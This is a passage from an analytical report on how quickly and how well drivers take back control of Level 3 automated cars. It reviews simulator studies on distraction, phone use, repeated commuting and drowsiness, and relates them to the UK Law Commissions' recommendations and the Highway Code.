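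### Late glances at the mirrors and speedometer

*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, 2017) reports an experiment, funded by German insurers, that followed drivers through the whole takeover. The team tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a stationary simulator. One group drove manually, another monitored the automation, and two others either read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The team chose Tetris because it is easy to learn and hard to put down. Each person in the automated groups took over control in five motorway scenarios of differing complexity.

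The researchers reported the time by which 90% of drivers had taken each action, which is more useful for safety than the average time. The sequence below is for drivers who had been doing highly distracting activities.

| Action | Time by which 90% of drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automated system | 7–8 seconds |
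| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

These times are much longer than the 1.14 seconds the Daimler drivers took to touch the wheel, but that figure is an average, and those drivers were not holding tablets or facing such varied situations. With a ten-second transition period, at least nine in ten of the German drivers would have taken over in time, but more than one in ten would have become responsible for the car before checking both its speed and what was behind it.

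Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) titled a later journal article *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*. But automation doesn't account for all of the 12 to 15 seconds. The manual drivers, who received a warning at the same point, were also slow to look at the mirrors and speedometer. The distracted drivers were at most five seconds slower, which would mean the manual drivers took about 7 to 10 seconds or more. However, a manual driver who delays checking a mirror has probably looked at it recently, whereas someone playing Tetris may not have done so for several minutes.

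People can also look sooner if they have to. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers in the BMW emergency who might need to change lanes first looked at a side mirror after about three seconds on average. The German drivers may have had more pressing things to look at. Their late glances did not lead to an obvious increase in crashes. In the insurers' German-language report, *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung*, collisions and critical situations were about as frequent among manual drivers. However, with 60 people in four groups, only a large difference would probably have shown up.

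### Steadiness after the takeover

Drivers who take control before they understand the traffic should drive worse, even if they take the wheel quickly. Zeeb and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), with 79 drivers. The lane markings faded in a bend, and the car gave four seconds' notice before the automation switched off. As soon as the automation switched off or the driver took over, a side wind pushed the car to the left for ten seconds.

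People who had been reading or watching a video put their hands on the wheel as quickly as people who had been doing nothing. But over the ten seconds of wind they averaged 28 or 29 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 20 centimetres for the others. Measuring only how quickly people took the wheel would have missed this difference. The extra 8 or 9 centimetres would rarely cause a collision, since a car 1.8 metres wide has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. The comparison group had only 11 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

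More than a third of the participants let the four seconds run out, including 36% of those who had no other activity. Some may have been holding the wheel and waiting for the system to finish. The simulator's system then stopped driving, whereas an ALKS car has to begin a controlled stop.

How long the unsteadiness lasts depends on what researchers measure. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) compared successive periods after the takeover, starting two seconds apart. The variation in steering angle stopped changing significantly after about eight seconds. Skin conductance, which rises and falls with stress and arousal, was still changing 10 to 12 seconds after the takeover. A car may therefore look steady before its driver has settled down, though a change in skin conductance does not by itself indicate bad driving.

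Lu and colleagues cite older experiments by Merat and colleagues (2014) and Desmond and colleagues (1998), which suggested that vehicle control might take 20 or even 40 seconds to stabilise fully. These figures are longer than the three to five seconds of unsteady driving that reviewers usually mention because they include small corrections that a passenger might not notice, as well as the period when the car visibly wanders. A driver in Britain would be legally responsible during nearly all of this time.

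### The type of hazard and mental load

Most of these experiments varied the time budget or the activity and kept the hazard the same. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) varied both the hazard and the mental load. Its 38 drivers (average age 28) each took over six times. In half the takeovers, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and in the other half, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Beforehand, the drivers did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

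The type of hazard affected how people controlled the car more than the mental task did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable when they took over for the pedestrian than for the blocked lane. A regulator who based the transition period only on what the driver was doing beforehand would therefore miss a large source of variation, which is what the driver has to do after taking over.

Azimi and colleagues' experiment could have missed an effect of distraction. Both tasks required listening and thinking, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road and their hands free. More importantly, the researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first steering or pedal input until the hazard was behind them or the car had stopped, so they didn't measure any delay a task caused before that input. They also recorded the car's movements only once a second. At that rate, it would be hard to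 detect a difference like the 0.68 seconds in braking time between Zeeb's least and most attentive drivers.

The difference between the hazards is easier to believe, but part of it comes from the events themselves. A driver can go around a stationary car as soon as they have seen that the next lane is free, but they must wait to see where a walking pedestrian will stop. This is the problem of projection again, and more notice helps only if the pedestrian is already visible.

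The researchers also measured heart rate, sweating and activity in the front of the brain, which a system might use to judge a driver's readiness. These signs varied with the tasks less consistently than the researchers had hoped. But *When Context Dominates* cites recent work in which drivers who felt they had little spare capacity took longer to take over. This seems to conflict with the Delft finding that people judged poorly whether they had seen enough, although feeling overloaded is different from feeling uninformed.

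### What simulators can and cannot show

Simulators let researchers leave a driver five seconds to avoid a crash, which would be unethical on a real motorway. They are also good for comparing conditions, because every participant can face exactly the same crash, with the same gap in the next lane. If distracted and undistracted drivers face an identical gust of wind and one group drifts further, the distraction is a plausible cause.

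The absolute times are less trustworthy. Kuehn and colleagues called theirs an approximation of the times in a real car, and cited studies in which simulator and real-car times correlated well. A correlation means that conditions which slow people down in the simulator also slow them down in a real car, but it would be just as high if everyone took two seconds longer in the simulator.

Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and this affects behaviour before the alert as well as after it. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, drivers looked at the central screen for an average of 12.6 seconds at a time. In a field study of people who entered addresses while driving a real car manually, the equivalent figure was 1.1 seconds. Zeeb and colleagues had expected to find a limit to how long people would go without looking at the road, but did not find one. They suspected that this was partly because there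 was no danger and partly because their instructions encouraged people to do the tasks.

If drivers look up more often in real cars than in simulators, simulator experiments overstate how much drivers have to catch up on. The experiments could also understate it, because someone who has used a self-driving feature every day for a year without incident may pay less attention than a nervous volunteer on their first drive.

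Trust in the system creates a similar difficulty. Gold and colleagues told participants that the system was flawless and did not need monitoring, and the German insurers' team told theirs that it would recognise every situation it could not handle. Such assurances are reasonable if the aim is to test people who have stopped watching the road, and the British scheme would let users assume the same. But a participant who trusts the system because a researcher has just vouched for it may behave differently from a customer who has read about a recall.

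Participants also expect something to happen, because they have practised with the alert and know that the experiment is about automated driving. In the 2016 Daimler experiment, a tenth of the drivers took over in the last scenario before the car asked them to, probably because it had slowed down and they guessed what was coming. The BMW researchers excluded four participants who had been watching the scenery and noticed the crash early. Excluding them made sense in an experiment about distracted drivers, but some people using real automated vehicles will be looking out of the window.

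Measured takeover times are probably too short because participants expect to have to take over. The researchers acknowledged that the two practice takeovers at Daimler may have sped up reactions, but may also have taught people to expect 12 seconds' notice, so that an emergency with only about half as much caught them out. Either way, the participants' situation was not much like that of a driver who receives a transition demand for the first time in three weeks.

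Some experiments used BMW employees or engineering students, who are likely to be more comfortable with new technology than the average motorist. The German insurers' experiment included people up to the age of 76, so it is a better guide to ordinary drivers. Its times were among the longest, but age may not be the reason, because its drivers also had tablets in their hands and faced more complicated situations.

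## Simulator experiments on non-driving activities

The earlier experiments from carmakers and insurers mostly compared a few tasks at a time. A regulator deciding what people may do in a self-driving car needs to see everyday activities compared using the same people and the same roads. The Department for Transport commissioned such a study and published it in January 2025.

### Six activities in two simulators

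The research agency Lacuna ran the study with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. They recruited 97 drivers and analysed data from 87, 63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough. They planned for each driver to make eight short trips, six with a different activity each and two with no activity.

For the two phone activities, people watched a short film with the phone in a dashboard cradle and played Tetris with it in their hands. For the two paper activities, they read a magazine and did a wordsearch or sudoku with a pen. For the last two, they sipped water from a lidded cup and pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls from a bag into a cup strapped below the chin.

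The car drove itself for two to four minutes before each alert. Some trips ended at roadworks, where the driver had to slow down. In others, the car was travelling at 37 mph in congestion until the traffic cleared and the driver had to speed up with it. The researchers rotated the order, pairing each activity with roadworks in half of the rotations and with congestion in the other half.

The researchers asked participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and allowed them 30 seconds. They did not tell participants about the ten-second minimum for ALKS, or what to do with the phone, pen or cup when the alert came. The study therefore tested how people respond without further guidance when there is no emergency.

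| Activity | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, UCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 5.25 s | 4.58 s | 82.6% | 12.1% |
| Wordsearch or sudoku | 4.67 s | 4.43 s | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| Pretend popcorn | 4.59 s | 4.02 s | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Film on a cradled phone | 4.57 s | 4.28 s | 43.5% | 15.5% |
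| Magazine | 4.50 s | 4.33 s | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| Drinking water | 3.87 s | 3.11 s | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Nothing (roadworks) | 3.58 s | 3.12 s | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Nothing (congestion) | 3.24 s | 3.08 s | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Drivers were slowest at both sites when using a handheld phone, which added roughly 1.5 to 2 seconds compared with having nothing to do. Drinking made little difference, probably because most people had already put the cup back in its holder when the alert came. The times for the four activities in between were too close to rank. At UCL, drivers were only 0.15 seconds quicker with the puzzle than with the handheld phone.

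Takeover times varied far more within each activity than the averages varied between activities. Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, for a driver drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, for a driver reading a magazine. Among UCL's magazine readers, the standard deviation was 3.39 seconds, more than twice the gap between the fastest and slowest activity averages there. A few slow takeovers also pulled the averages up. For the handheld phone at UCL, the mean was 4.58 seconds and the median was 3.74 seconds.

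The researchers excluded anyone who took more than 30 seconds or never took over, so these figures omit the slowest cases. The results also do not include the number of takeovers that lasted more than ten seconds, which is probably what a regulator would most like to know. The Department for Transport reports in one place that many people took far longer than ten seconds, and in another that most took over within ten. Both statements could be true, but they suggest quite different levels of risk.

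The study is also weak evidence that the slow participants needed all the time they took. They knew of no deadline, and the alert was a beep and a message, without the vibration that an ALKS car must add within four seconds. Some might have moved faster if the car had kept alerting them. The study better supports the department's claim that people will interpret a vague instruction very differently. One of its examples is the participants who put the lid back on their pen before taking over.

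Some of the written findings contradict the tables. The summary describes magazine takeovers as "quicker and more consistent", but they were slower than water takeovers at both sites and slower than popcorn takeovers at UCL, where their times also had one of the widest spreads. The summary also associates phones with short takeover times, although the handheld phone had the longest average of any activity. The tables are the better guide, and they do not suggest that reading a magazine behind the wheel is particularly safe.

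### Taking over with the film still playing

Many people started driving before they had finished with the phone. Some tried to pause the film, gave up and took the wheel, while others left it running. The Tetris soundtrack, which got more intense as the game went on, continued after people had put the phone down on the passenger seat. Some kept glancing back at the phone or tried again to switch it off while driving.

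This is one reason a quick takeover can be a bad one. Suppose two drivers are each watching a film as their cars approach roadworks. One brakes after three seconds with the film still playing. The other pauses the film, reads the sign, checks a mirror and takes over after seven seconds. The first driver has the shorter takeover time but knows less about the road and still has the film to distract them.

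The researchers counted handheld phone users as having fully stopped only if they paused the game and put the phone on the passenger seat. They recorded a partial stop if someone put the phone down with the music still playing or dropped it in their lap. Magazine readers had no sound to turn off, so they could not fall short in that way. At UCL, 12.1% of phone users fully stopped, but the rest were not necessarily still holding the phone when they resumed driving.

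The 82.6% figure at Loughborough is harder to explain. Only Loughborough required participants to say "Ready to drive" before they got control, which may have prompted them to tidy up. But that should also have made them tidier with magazines, puzzles, cups and popcorn, and the two sites were within six percentage points of each other for all of those.

The results from the two sites differed widely only for phones. Perhaps the game was easier to pause at one site, or the people coding the videos applied the rule differently. Until the cause is known, neither percentage is a usable estimate of how many drivers would put a phone away. The result for films is more dependable, because people at both sites were much less likely to stop the film than to put down anything made of paper or plastic.

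Loughborough's average was 0.16 to 0.76 seconds longer than UCL's in every row of the table, which may be partly because participants there had to speak a phrase. The site difference was not statistically significant overall, and with only 24 people at Loughborough it could be chance. Even so, it would be a mistake to average the two sites' figures, because Loughborough measured when people said they were ready and UCL measured when they first did something.

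### What people looked at afterwards

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked from the alert until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving. On average, people looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds, the speedometer for less than two seconds, and the rear-view and right-hand mirrors for about 0.6 seconds combined. At Loughborough they looked at the phone, magazine or other activity for 0.91 seconds, longer than they looked at the mirrors. Five people never looked in a mirror on any of their trips.

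The Department for Transport treats this as a sign that people failed to check what was around them. That is a reasonable worry, especially in the congestion scenario, where the driver was about to accelerate among other cars. It is less clear that the activities caused this. At UCL, people who had been reading a magazine looked in the mirrors for 0.70 seconds, while people with nothing to do looked for 0.77 seconds in congestion and 0.51 seconds at the roadworks.

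It is also uncertain whether 0.6 seconds is unusually low, because the researchers did not record the same people driving manually throughout. A driver who stays in the left-hand lane for half a minute and overtakes nobody may not use the mirrors much anyway. The totals leave out when the first glance happened, which matters more than total glance time because one look in the mirror before touching the wheel is as useful as several looks 20 seconds later. The researchers recommend measuring the timing of the first glance in future studies.

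The speed data better indicate that phones leave people less aware. In the congestion scenario, drivers had to notice that the traffic was speeding up and then reach 45 mph. The table gives the average time from their first use of the wheel or pedals until they reached that speed.

| Activity before the takeover | Loughborough | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 s | 6.2 s |
| Film on a cradled phone | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
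| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.9 s | 8.7 s |

Both phone activities delayed people significantly, whereas popcorn, magazines and puzzles did not. Timing started only after the takeover, so this delay adds to any delay in taking over. Drivers might also accelerate slowly out of caution, but it is hard to see why only phone users would have done so.

The equivalent figures for roadworks are much less useful. The researchers timed how long people took to slow to 60 mph once they were close enough to see the 50 mph limit on an overhead gantry. This took 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and less than five at Loughborough. The department concludes that films, popcorn, water and puzzles significantly delayed UCL's participants compared with Loughborough's. But the gap was widest among people with nothing to do, who took 18.9 seconds at UCL and 2.6 at Loughborough, so a difference between the simulators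 or the measurements is a much more likely cause.

The lane-keeping results have a similar problem. UCL's participants drifted on about half of their trips, including 46% of the congestion trips and 57% of the roadworks trips on which they had nothing to do. At Loughborough, the figures for those trips were 12.5% and 21%. Some UCL participants complained that the steering felt too light or too stiff.

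No activity had a significant effect on drifting at either site. The second Daimler experiment found that reading or watching a video did affect drifting, but by only 8 or 9 centimetres. The British researchers counted a drift only if the car strayed by more than half its width or a wheel crossed the line, so they would have missed most effects of that size.

Participants' ratings of their own awareness barely differed between activities, but they rated phones and puzzles as far more immersive (3.4 to 3.9 out of 5) than eating and drinking (1.7 to 2.6). One said that after Tetris "you kind of forget where you are". As in the Delft video experiments, people's confidence that they have seen enough seems to be a poor indicator of whether they have.

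### Short trips and unusually suitable drivers

Participants had good reason to expect the next alert, because each session included eight, none more than about four minutes after the car set off. The scenarios also repeated, so anyone who had already seen the roadworks knew to slow down. A driver 40 minutes into a film would not have the same reason to expect an alert, and would not know the hazard in advance.

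Some participants also seem not to have realised that they were free to ignore the road. The briefing did not stress this, and the magazine readers in particular kept looking up. Those who chose a recorded talk over an animated film or a nature documentary tended to look around while listening. This probably made the takeovers quicker and the drivers more aware than they would be in a car they had learned to trust.

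The sample excluded people who wear glasses, because glasses would have interfered with the eye tracker, and people with speeding fines, certain medical conditions or a tendency to car sickness. Only ten of the 87 participants were over 65. Excluding people who wear glasses is a serious gap in research on reading, since many older drivers would have to change glasses before they could see the road properly.

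The researchers chose the activities, whereas in the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), 49 drivers brought their own devices on five consecutive days. The Department for Transport suspected that people would find it harder to leave activities they had chosen themselves. An earlier doctoral thesis by Kathrin Zeeb suggests the opposite. In a critical situation, people who had chosen their own task took over in 2.4 seconds, while people assigned the same kind of task took 3 seconds. People may choose activities they know they can easily interrupt.

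### Hands, eyes and attention

The British study compared playing a game on a handheld phone with watching a film on a phone in a cradle, so it cannot separate the effect of holding the phone from the effect of the game. Other researchers have changed one feature of a task while keeping the rest the same. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues summarised many of these experiments in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. Most of the team worked for German carmakers or their suppliers.

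Holding something delays steering more than braking, which drivers can do while their hands are still busy. In one experiment, people read an article on a tablet that was either in their hands or fixed to the car. When they had to steer around something, those holding the tablet took 2.8 seconds and the others took 2.25 seconds. When they only had to brake, the times were 3.1 and 2.9 seconds. In another experiment, people had their hands in a bag of toy shapes when the alert came. This delayed them by about 0.7 seconds if they had to change lanes, but not measurably if they had to stop.

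Another team gave people the same texting task on either a handheld or a mounted tablet. The handheld group took longer to get their hands to the wheel (1.78 seconds compared with 1.33) and drove less well afterwards. The increase in their overall takeover time was not statistically significant, so measuring takeover time alone would have given no clear reason to prefer a mounted screen.

Drivers take longer to resume control when the situation is not urgent. In non-urgent tests on real roads, people reading a print magazine took 5 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 3.5 seconds for people playing Tetris on a mounted screen. The same researchers asked some participants to find an object in a closed bag on the back seat. They took 5.1 seconds to take over, while people who had stayed facing forwards took 3 to 3.6 seconds. Few experiments have examined posture, but the result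 is unsurprising, and it applies to drivers who turn round to deal with a child.

Tasks that occupy people's eyes have a less consistent effect. In the real-road experiment, people playing Tetris on a mounted device first looked at the road about two seconds later than people listening to an audiobook, but they touched the wheel and switched off the automation no later. They therefore had about two seconds less to look at the road before acting, a difference that takeover time alone does not show.

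Other comparisons point in different directions:

- People doing a visual search task reacted about half a second later than people doing a memory task by ear.
- People who read quiz questions took longer to take over than people who heard them, but the difference was not significant.
- A third team compared a visual search task, a spoken memory task and no task. They found no significant differences in takeover time, although more people crashed after the visual one.

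Jarosch and colleagues concluded that visual tasks affect how well people take over more than how fast. They also favoured displays close to the windscreen, because people can look quickly between the display and the road. The British film-watchers had such a display, a phone mounted on the dashboard, but were about as slow as the magazine readers, so being able to look up easily does not make people do so or stop what they are doing.

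How absorbed a driver is when the alert comes may matter more than which activity they are doing. The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Marti and colleagues (2022) in which participants read scrolling text aloud from a tablet, some of them right up to the takeover request. Those who were completely immersed crashed more often than those with no distraction. Two drivers reading the same magazine could differ in the same way if one is mid-sentence and the other is turning the page.

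Mental effort by itself has the least predictable effect. In one experiment, a game of twenty questions changed where people looked but did not significantly affect how quickly or how well they took over. In another, people talking on the phone braked faster than people with nothing to do. A conversation can distract a driver or keep them alert. In the 2026 experiment by Azimi and colleagues, mental tasks mattered less than the type of hazard.

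Games have produced contradictory results too. Jiang, Wang and Tang (2024), whom the department cites, found that people playing games took over faster than people monitoring the car. In the British study, drivers playing Tetris were the slowest to take over. The department suggests that holding the phone explains the difference. This fits the experiments on handheld and mounted devices, but the department has not tested Tetris on a built-in screen.

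Some of these null results probably result from how the experiments were designed. Jarosch and colleagues found that differences between activities tended to shrink as situations became more urgent, since everyone then reacts about as fast as they can. A regulator should not conclude from an emergency experiment that an activity will cause no delay in a routine handover.

### Unfinished tasks and screens that go blank

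Drivers may also be slow to take over because they want to finish what they are doing. In one experiment, researchers paid participants for every text message they completed on a mounted tablet, and timed the alert for when they had only a few characters left to type and the car was eight seconds from a sharp bend. Participants carried on with about 70% of the messages, took over with one hand on the wheel and steered less well as a result. The payment exaggerated the temptation to finish, but a driver about to send a message to their boss may feel something similar.

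Blanking the screen removes the driver's choice about when to stop. Jarosch and colleagues report that locking the task at the moment of the alert improved reaction times and made people feel safer. It would also have solved the British participants' trouble with the pause button. The British researchers avoided built-in screens because ALKS rules already require those screens to cut out, and the researchers wanted to see how people would stop on their own. They caution that a driver may still be thinking about the film after it disappears.

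Training can help with activities that a car cannot switch off. The Department for Transport cites a 2020 study by Shaw and colleagues, who taught people a routine of checking, assessing and then taking over. After a takeover notification, people who had learned the routine spent 1.8 seconds looking back at what they had been doing, compared with 11.2 seconds for people who had only read an operating manual. The British study gave its participants no such routine, so some of the untidy takeovers it recorded may be preventable.

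### What the Law Commissions would allow

The Law Commissions reached their view on permitted activities three years before the British study appeared. They started from the principle that people who are not responsible for driving should be free to do other things, provided they can still respond to a transition demand. In Recommendation 3, they asked regulators to write guidance on what a user-in-charge may do, put it in the Highway Code and publicise it. The Commissions suggested separate lists of acceptable and unacceptable activities.

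Breaking the Highway Code is not in itself an offence, although courts take breaches into account. The Commissions cited a 2019 poll in which a third of motorists said they had not read the Code since their driving test.

The evidence does not divide activities neatly into two lists, although lists would be easy to remember. With the same phone in the same cradle, people listening to a talk were attentive, while people watching a horror film were absorbed. Guidance might do better to tell people how to carry out activities. It could advise them to keep loose objects where they can put them down quickly, stay facing forwards, and stop the activity completely before taking the wheel. It should probably also mention headphones. Jarosch and colleagues knew of no experiments on them, but in a study that used only a visual alert, people noticing it late raised the time by which 95% had responded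 from 5.6 seconds to 20.1. Someone whose headphones block an audible alert may respond just as late.

Recommendation 4 would make three things criminal offences, at least initially:

- using a handheld phone or similar device
- being in a position to see any other screen, unless it cuts out at the start of a transition demand
- sleeping

The first two would extend existing rules for drivers to users-in-charge. Regulation 110 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 bans drivers from using handheld devices, except for some emergency calls. Regulation 109 bans them from having a screen in view that shows anything unrelated to driving or navigation. The Commissions expected to relax only the second rule, because checking email on the car's own screen is one of the attractions of a self-driving car. They described the other restrictions as a precaution that the government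 could lift as evidence accumulated.

Under these rules, both phone activities in the British study would be illegal and the other four would not. Takeover times alone give only weak support for making phone use a criminal offence while allowing puzzles. At Loughborough, drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer to take over when using a handheld phone than when doing a puzzle, and at UCL the difference was negligible.

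The participants may have noticed this. About two thirds thought the handheld phone should be banned, and 56% thought puzzles should be too. When asked which activities should not be allowed, 4% at Loughborough and 20% at UCL ticked "None of the above". The Department for Transport seems to have misread this as wanting to allow no activities, when it more naturally means that they would ban nothing.

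A better argument for the ban is what happens after the takeover. Unlike a puzzle book, a phone keeps playing or sending notifications when its owner starts to drive. The phone activities were also the ones that delayed people in matching the speed of the traffic. Someone still using a phone once they take over is breaking the ordinary law for drivers, and a ban that also applies before the takeover leaves less doubt about when they should have put it down.

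The lockout experiment and the number of people who left their films running both give reasonable support to the exception for screens that cut out. Cutting out the screen stops the activity, but it doesn't tell the person what is happening on the road. The exception's wording might also cover a phone in a cradle if the car could blank it. That would be sensible on this evidence, since the difficulty was that the film did not stop.

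None of these experiments tested sleeping, and the British trips were too short for anyone to get drowsy. The Commissions' reason for the offence was simply that users have to remain receptive to a transition demand. A ban might deter someone from reclining the seat for a nap, but it would be less effective against someone who nods off unintentionally.

### What has become law

The government adopted part of this in July 2022. It added a section on self-driving vehicles to the Highway Code and amended regulation 109 to let a person in a car officially recognised as self-driving view other content on its built-in screen while the car drove itself. The new section included instructions to stay in the driving seat and not to become too distracted to take back control. It did not include the two lists the Commissions had suggested.

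The ban on handheld phones remains in force, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not seem to have weakened it, because the user-in-charge still counts as the driver and their immunity does not cover holding a phone.

Sleeping has not become a separate offence, but someone who slept through a valid transition demand could face the same charges as anyone else who missed it. The government could still introduce a specific rule against sleeping by regulation.

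In December 2025, the department set out a starting position for the remaining rules that was close to Recommendation 4. Its own study provides some support for keeping the phone ban, but much less guidance on how to regulate books, puzzles and food.

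## Repeated use, drowsiness and sleep

Unlike most participants in these experiments, a commuter would use the same self-driving feature on the same road every day, get used to it, and perhaps become bored or doze off. A few researchers have tested how this affects takeovers, either by bringing people back over several days or by studying drivers who were tired or had just woken up.

### Five days of commuting

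The RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, worked with the University of Nottingham on the five-day study mentioned earlier, in which drivers brought their own devices. Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019), in *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, tested 49 people in a simulator. The drivers made a 30-minute trip to work at the same time each day from Monday to Friday. They drove for about five minutes, could then let the car drive itself at 70 mph along a dual carriageway for about 20 minutes, and drove the last few minutes into the city. The researchers put no limits on what people did, but warned them that they might have to take over "given appropriate notice".

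More than 80% used a smartphone. Up to a quarter read books, magazines or papers, and others used laptops or tablets. One person slept on Wednesday and two slept on Friday. Some propped a book or laptop against the steering wheel, and one held reading material where it completely blocked their view of the road. Nobody had to use the automation, but on average people switched it on about eight seconds after it became available.

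On ordinary days, the car alerted people 60 seconds before the handover to prepare to drive, and again ten seconds before it to take control. They could request control sooner, but the car handed over after 60 seconds even if they were not ready.

| Measure | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the activity while the car drove | About 70% | Over 80% |
| Average time from the 60-second notice to the first look at the road | 7 s | 4 s |
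| Average time from the notice to having both hands on the wheel | 16 s | 20 s |
| People still using their things or packing them away after the notice | 14 | 17 |
| People looking at the road when they got control | 22 | 39 |
| People visibly or audibly startled by the handover | 26 | 6 |

Burnett and colleagues thought people were becoming complacent, because they took longer to reach for the wheel and more of them carried on with their activities. The evidence for this is mixed. The number who carried on rose from 14 to 17, which could be chance, and someone who takes hold of the wheel after 20 seconds still has 40 seconds to look around. More worryingly, two people on Monday and four on Friday took over a minute to put their hands on the wheel, by which time the car had already handed over control. Three of the four on Friday had a countdown timer, which they may have used to judge how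 long they could carry on.

Steering was poor at first but improved over the week. On Monday, three seconds after the handover, the average car was just over two metres left of the lane centre, partly in the next lane. It was still about 1.5 metres off centre after ten seconds. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers took about eight seconds to get back into their lane. By Thursday and Friday they stayed inside it, although they were still 0.5 to 0.8 metres off centre.

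Clumsiness alone does not easily explain the two-metre figure, because clumsy drivers should stray in both directions and their errors should partly cancel out. Some drivers may have meant to move into the left-hand lane, but the researchers doubted this because drivers tried to return to their original lane. A quirk of the simulator's steering may also explain the figure. The improvement over the week is more reliable because everyone used the same simulator each day, although part of it may have come from drivers getting used to the simulator.

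### The emergency takeover in fog

On Thursday, thick fog appeared partway through the automated stretch, and the car gave drivers only ten seconds' notice to take over. They then kept to their lane better than on any of the first three days.

This does not mean that short notice is safer. By Thursday people had practised three times, and their lane keeping on Friday, with 60 seconds' notice, was not significantly different from Thursday's. The fog also gave them a reason to slow down, and there was little traffic nearby and nothing to steer around. Burnett and colleagues suspected that the urgent alarm made people concentrate harder, which fits the participants' ratings of their attention, but their speed and lane position still varied more after the takeover than during manual driving earlier that day.

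The researchers also tested two ways of helping people take over. Half the participants had a display that showed the condition of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. In the fog, they had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others. Separately, about half received a prompt to check for hazards before taking control. Of these, 36% checked their side mirrors, compared with almost nobody among those told only to take control.

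Neither aid made people's driving measurably steadier over the next ten seconds, but the mirror checks had little chance to help because nobody needed to change lanes.

### Practice and trust

People's average trust in the car was already 5.4 out of 7 on Monday and generally rose during the week, and the emergency did not reduce it. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that trust may have grown because the car correctly prompted them to take over in the fog. That would be reasonable, since the car had either handled the driving or given notice every time. The experiment included no false alarms or undetected hazards, so it could not test how people would respond to a less reliable system.

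With practice, drivers learn what the alert means, where to put their feet and how the car responds to the wheel. But each uneventful trip also gives them a reason to trust the car and look up less, so they know less about the traffic when the alert comes. A regular user could therefore take the wheel more smoothly than a nervous beginner but be less prepared for a van pulling out.

Over the week, fewer drivers were startled and steering improved, but drivers spent less time looking at the road while the car drove itself. On Friday they looked up sooner after the notice than on Monday, but then waited an average of seven seconds before looking again, up from four.

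Some of the improvement may also have come from familiarity with the route. Every routine handover happened at the same place, and the researchers suspected that people had learned to recognise it. Commuters would have the same advantage at their usual motorway exit, but not if roadworks required a handover somewhere else.

In a follow-up study, *How will drivers and passengers interact in future automated vehicles?*, Large, Harvey and Burnett (2024) put a passenger beside each of 17 drivers for several simulator trips. According to the Road Safety Knowledge Centre, the drivers still braked and accelerated erratically and wavered in their lane during the first ten seconds after taking over.

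### Whether people lose their driving skills

Some respondents to the Law Commissions feared that driving skills would fade as people drove less. Kinnear and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found no study of conditionally automated driving that had lasted longer than five days. A five-day experiment cannot test whether skills fade, particularly when participants drive part of every trip themselves.

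People who have not touched the controls for 20 minutes need to get used to them again, however well they drive, so unsteadiness just after a takeover is not evidence of lost skill. Burnett and colleagues compare this with a 2016 experiment in which Russell and colleagues altered a car's steering response between laps of a circuit. Drivers turned the wheel too far or not far enough, even when they knew about the change beforehand. Russell's team argued that people can adjust only by driving, and suggested that the car and driver share control for a while after a handover.

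A real loss of skill would probably develop over months or years, and could affect how well people anticipate hazards as well as how they steer. To measure it, researchers would have to follow regular users of automation and compare them with similar people who still drove themselves. The concern is plausible, but these short experiments cannot show how large the loss would be or how much longer a transition period should be to allow for it.

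### Drowsiness from having little to do

Even well-rested people can become drowsy when a task demands very little of them, which psychologists call passive fatigue. Jamson and colleagues (2013), whose work Kinnear and colleagues describe, measured it in a simulator by recording how often people's eyelids drooped until their eyes were at least 80% closed, excluding blinks. This took up 3.8% of the time when the car drove itself and 1.8% when people drove. Their eyes drooped more in light traffic, when there was less to look at.

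*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports similar results for people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, nodded off more often and reacted more slowly when supervising a self-driving car than when driving. But supervision is especially dull, and a user-in-charge does not have to do it.

The effect of drowsiness on takeovers is less clear. Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) compared alert and drowsy drivers in an experiment with 47 people. They kept one group alert with measures such as coffee and exercise, and gave them only five minutes of automated driving at a time. For the other group, they waited until two trained observers, helped by eyelid measurements, judged each driver drowsy enough. The two groups did not differ significantly in takeover time, but the drowsy drivers showed more strain and behaved less confidently.

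A simple takeover may not reveal the harm that drowsiness could do in heavy traffic. In a 2019 review, Radlmayr and colleagues found that drowsiness had little or no effect on takeovers at the levels tested. They still advised against extreme drowsiness, and noted that some people become drowsy much faster than others.

In *Asleep at the automated wheel* (2019), Vogelpohl and colleagues tested 60 drivers in four groups of 15. Two groups were short of sleep, and two had slept normally but drove for a long time. In each pair, one group used automation and the other drove manually. Participants were aged 18 to 87, according to *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, a summary by UDV, the German insurers' accident research organisation. The researchers staged the takeover after about an hour for the rested drivers. For drivers short of sleep, they waited for signs of tiredness, such as a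 fixed gaze or eyes closed for about a second.

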